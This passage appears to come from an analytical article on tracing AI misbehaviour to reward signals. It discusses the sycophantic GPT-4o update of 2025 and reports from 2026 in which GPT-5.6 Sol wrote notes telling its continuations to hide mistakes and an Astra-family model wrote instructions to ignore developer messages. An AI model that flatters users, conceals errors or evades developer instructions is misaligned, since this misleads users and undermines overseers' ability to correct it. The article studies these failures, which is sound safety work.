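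Detecting rare effects also requires the matched comparison used to find the goblins. Suppose the grader subtracts 1 whenever the reasoning admits to a harmful goal, and 0.1% of rollouts contain such an admission. Averaged over all rollouts, the difference is −0.001, or 0.2% of a standard deviation of 0.5. Among rollouts with an admission, it is −1, or two standard deviations. The auditor has to know which admissions to look for, and at that frequency 10,000 rollouts would contain only about ten.

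### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

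The post bases its explanation on the list of what had changed and calls it an early assessment. It doesn't describe any comparison of scores under the separate signals. A shorter OpenAI post from a few days before, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and doesn't mention a weakened primary signal. Neither post reports a run without the rating signal. The first post's explanation is plausible, but it has less support than the one in the goblin case, where the researchers had scores from each signal.

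To see how the mechanism could work, suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a frank answer to the same prompt, while the rating signal and another change to the reward each score the flattering answer 0.2 higher.

| Reward | Flattering answer minus frank answer |
|---|---|
| Primary signal alone | −0.3 |
| With the rating signal | −0.1 |
| With the other change | −0.1 |
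| With both | +0.1 |

Flattery raises the total reward only when the changes are combined, even though the primary signal has the same weight and gives the same scores as before. OpenAI's process could miss this effect because it tests many small adjustments independently and then combines them into one model. With saved rollouts, OpenAI could check its explanation by labelling the flattering answers and comparing their scores under each signal before and after the update.

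OpenAI's pre-launch tests were poorly suited to catching sycophancy. None of its deployment evaluations measured it, and the general evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI launched the model based on that result. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. The new reward used the same kind of data, so a model trained on it would tend to do well in the trial.

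### Reports since September 2026

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Two of the reports involve reward. According to *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes during training telling their own continuations to hide mistakes, and OpenAI's assessment is that misleading answers had earned higher rewards.

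The other report concerns an unreleased model from the Astra family that wrote instructions into its working summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages. The Romanian news agency Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI identified 27 such summaries and saw no obvious reward advantage to explain them. With so few examples, a moderate advantage would be hard to detect. If each summary came from a separate rollout, the average reward of the 27 has a standard error of about a fifth of the reward's standard deviation, so an advantage of twice that size could be mistaken for chance. Even a true advantage of zero wouldn't rule out the reward as the cause, because the habit could have been rewarded on other tasks, as the goblins were under the Nerdy prompt.
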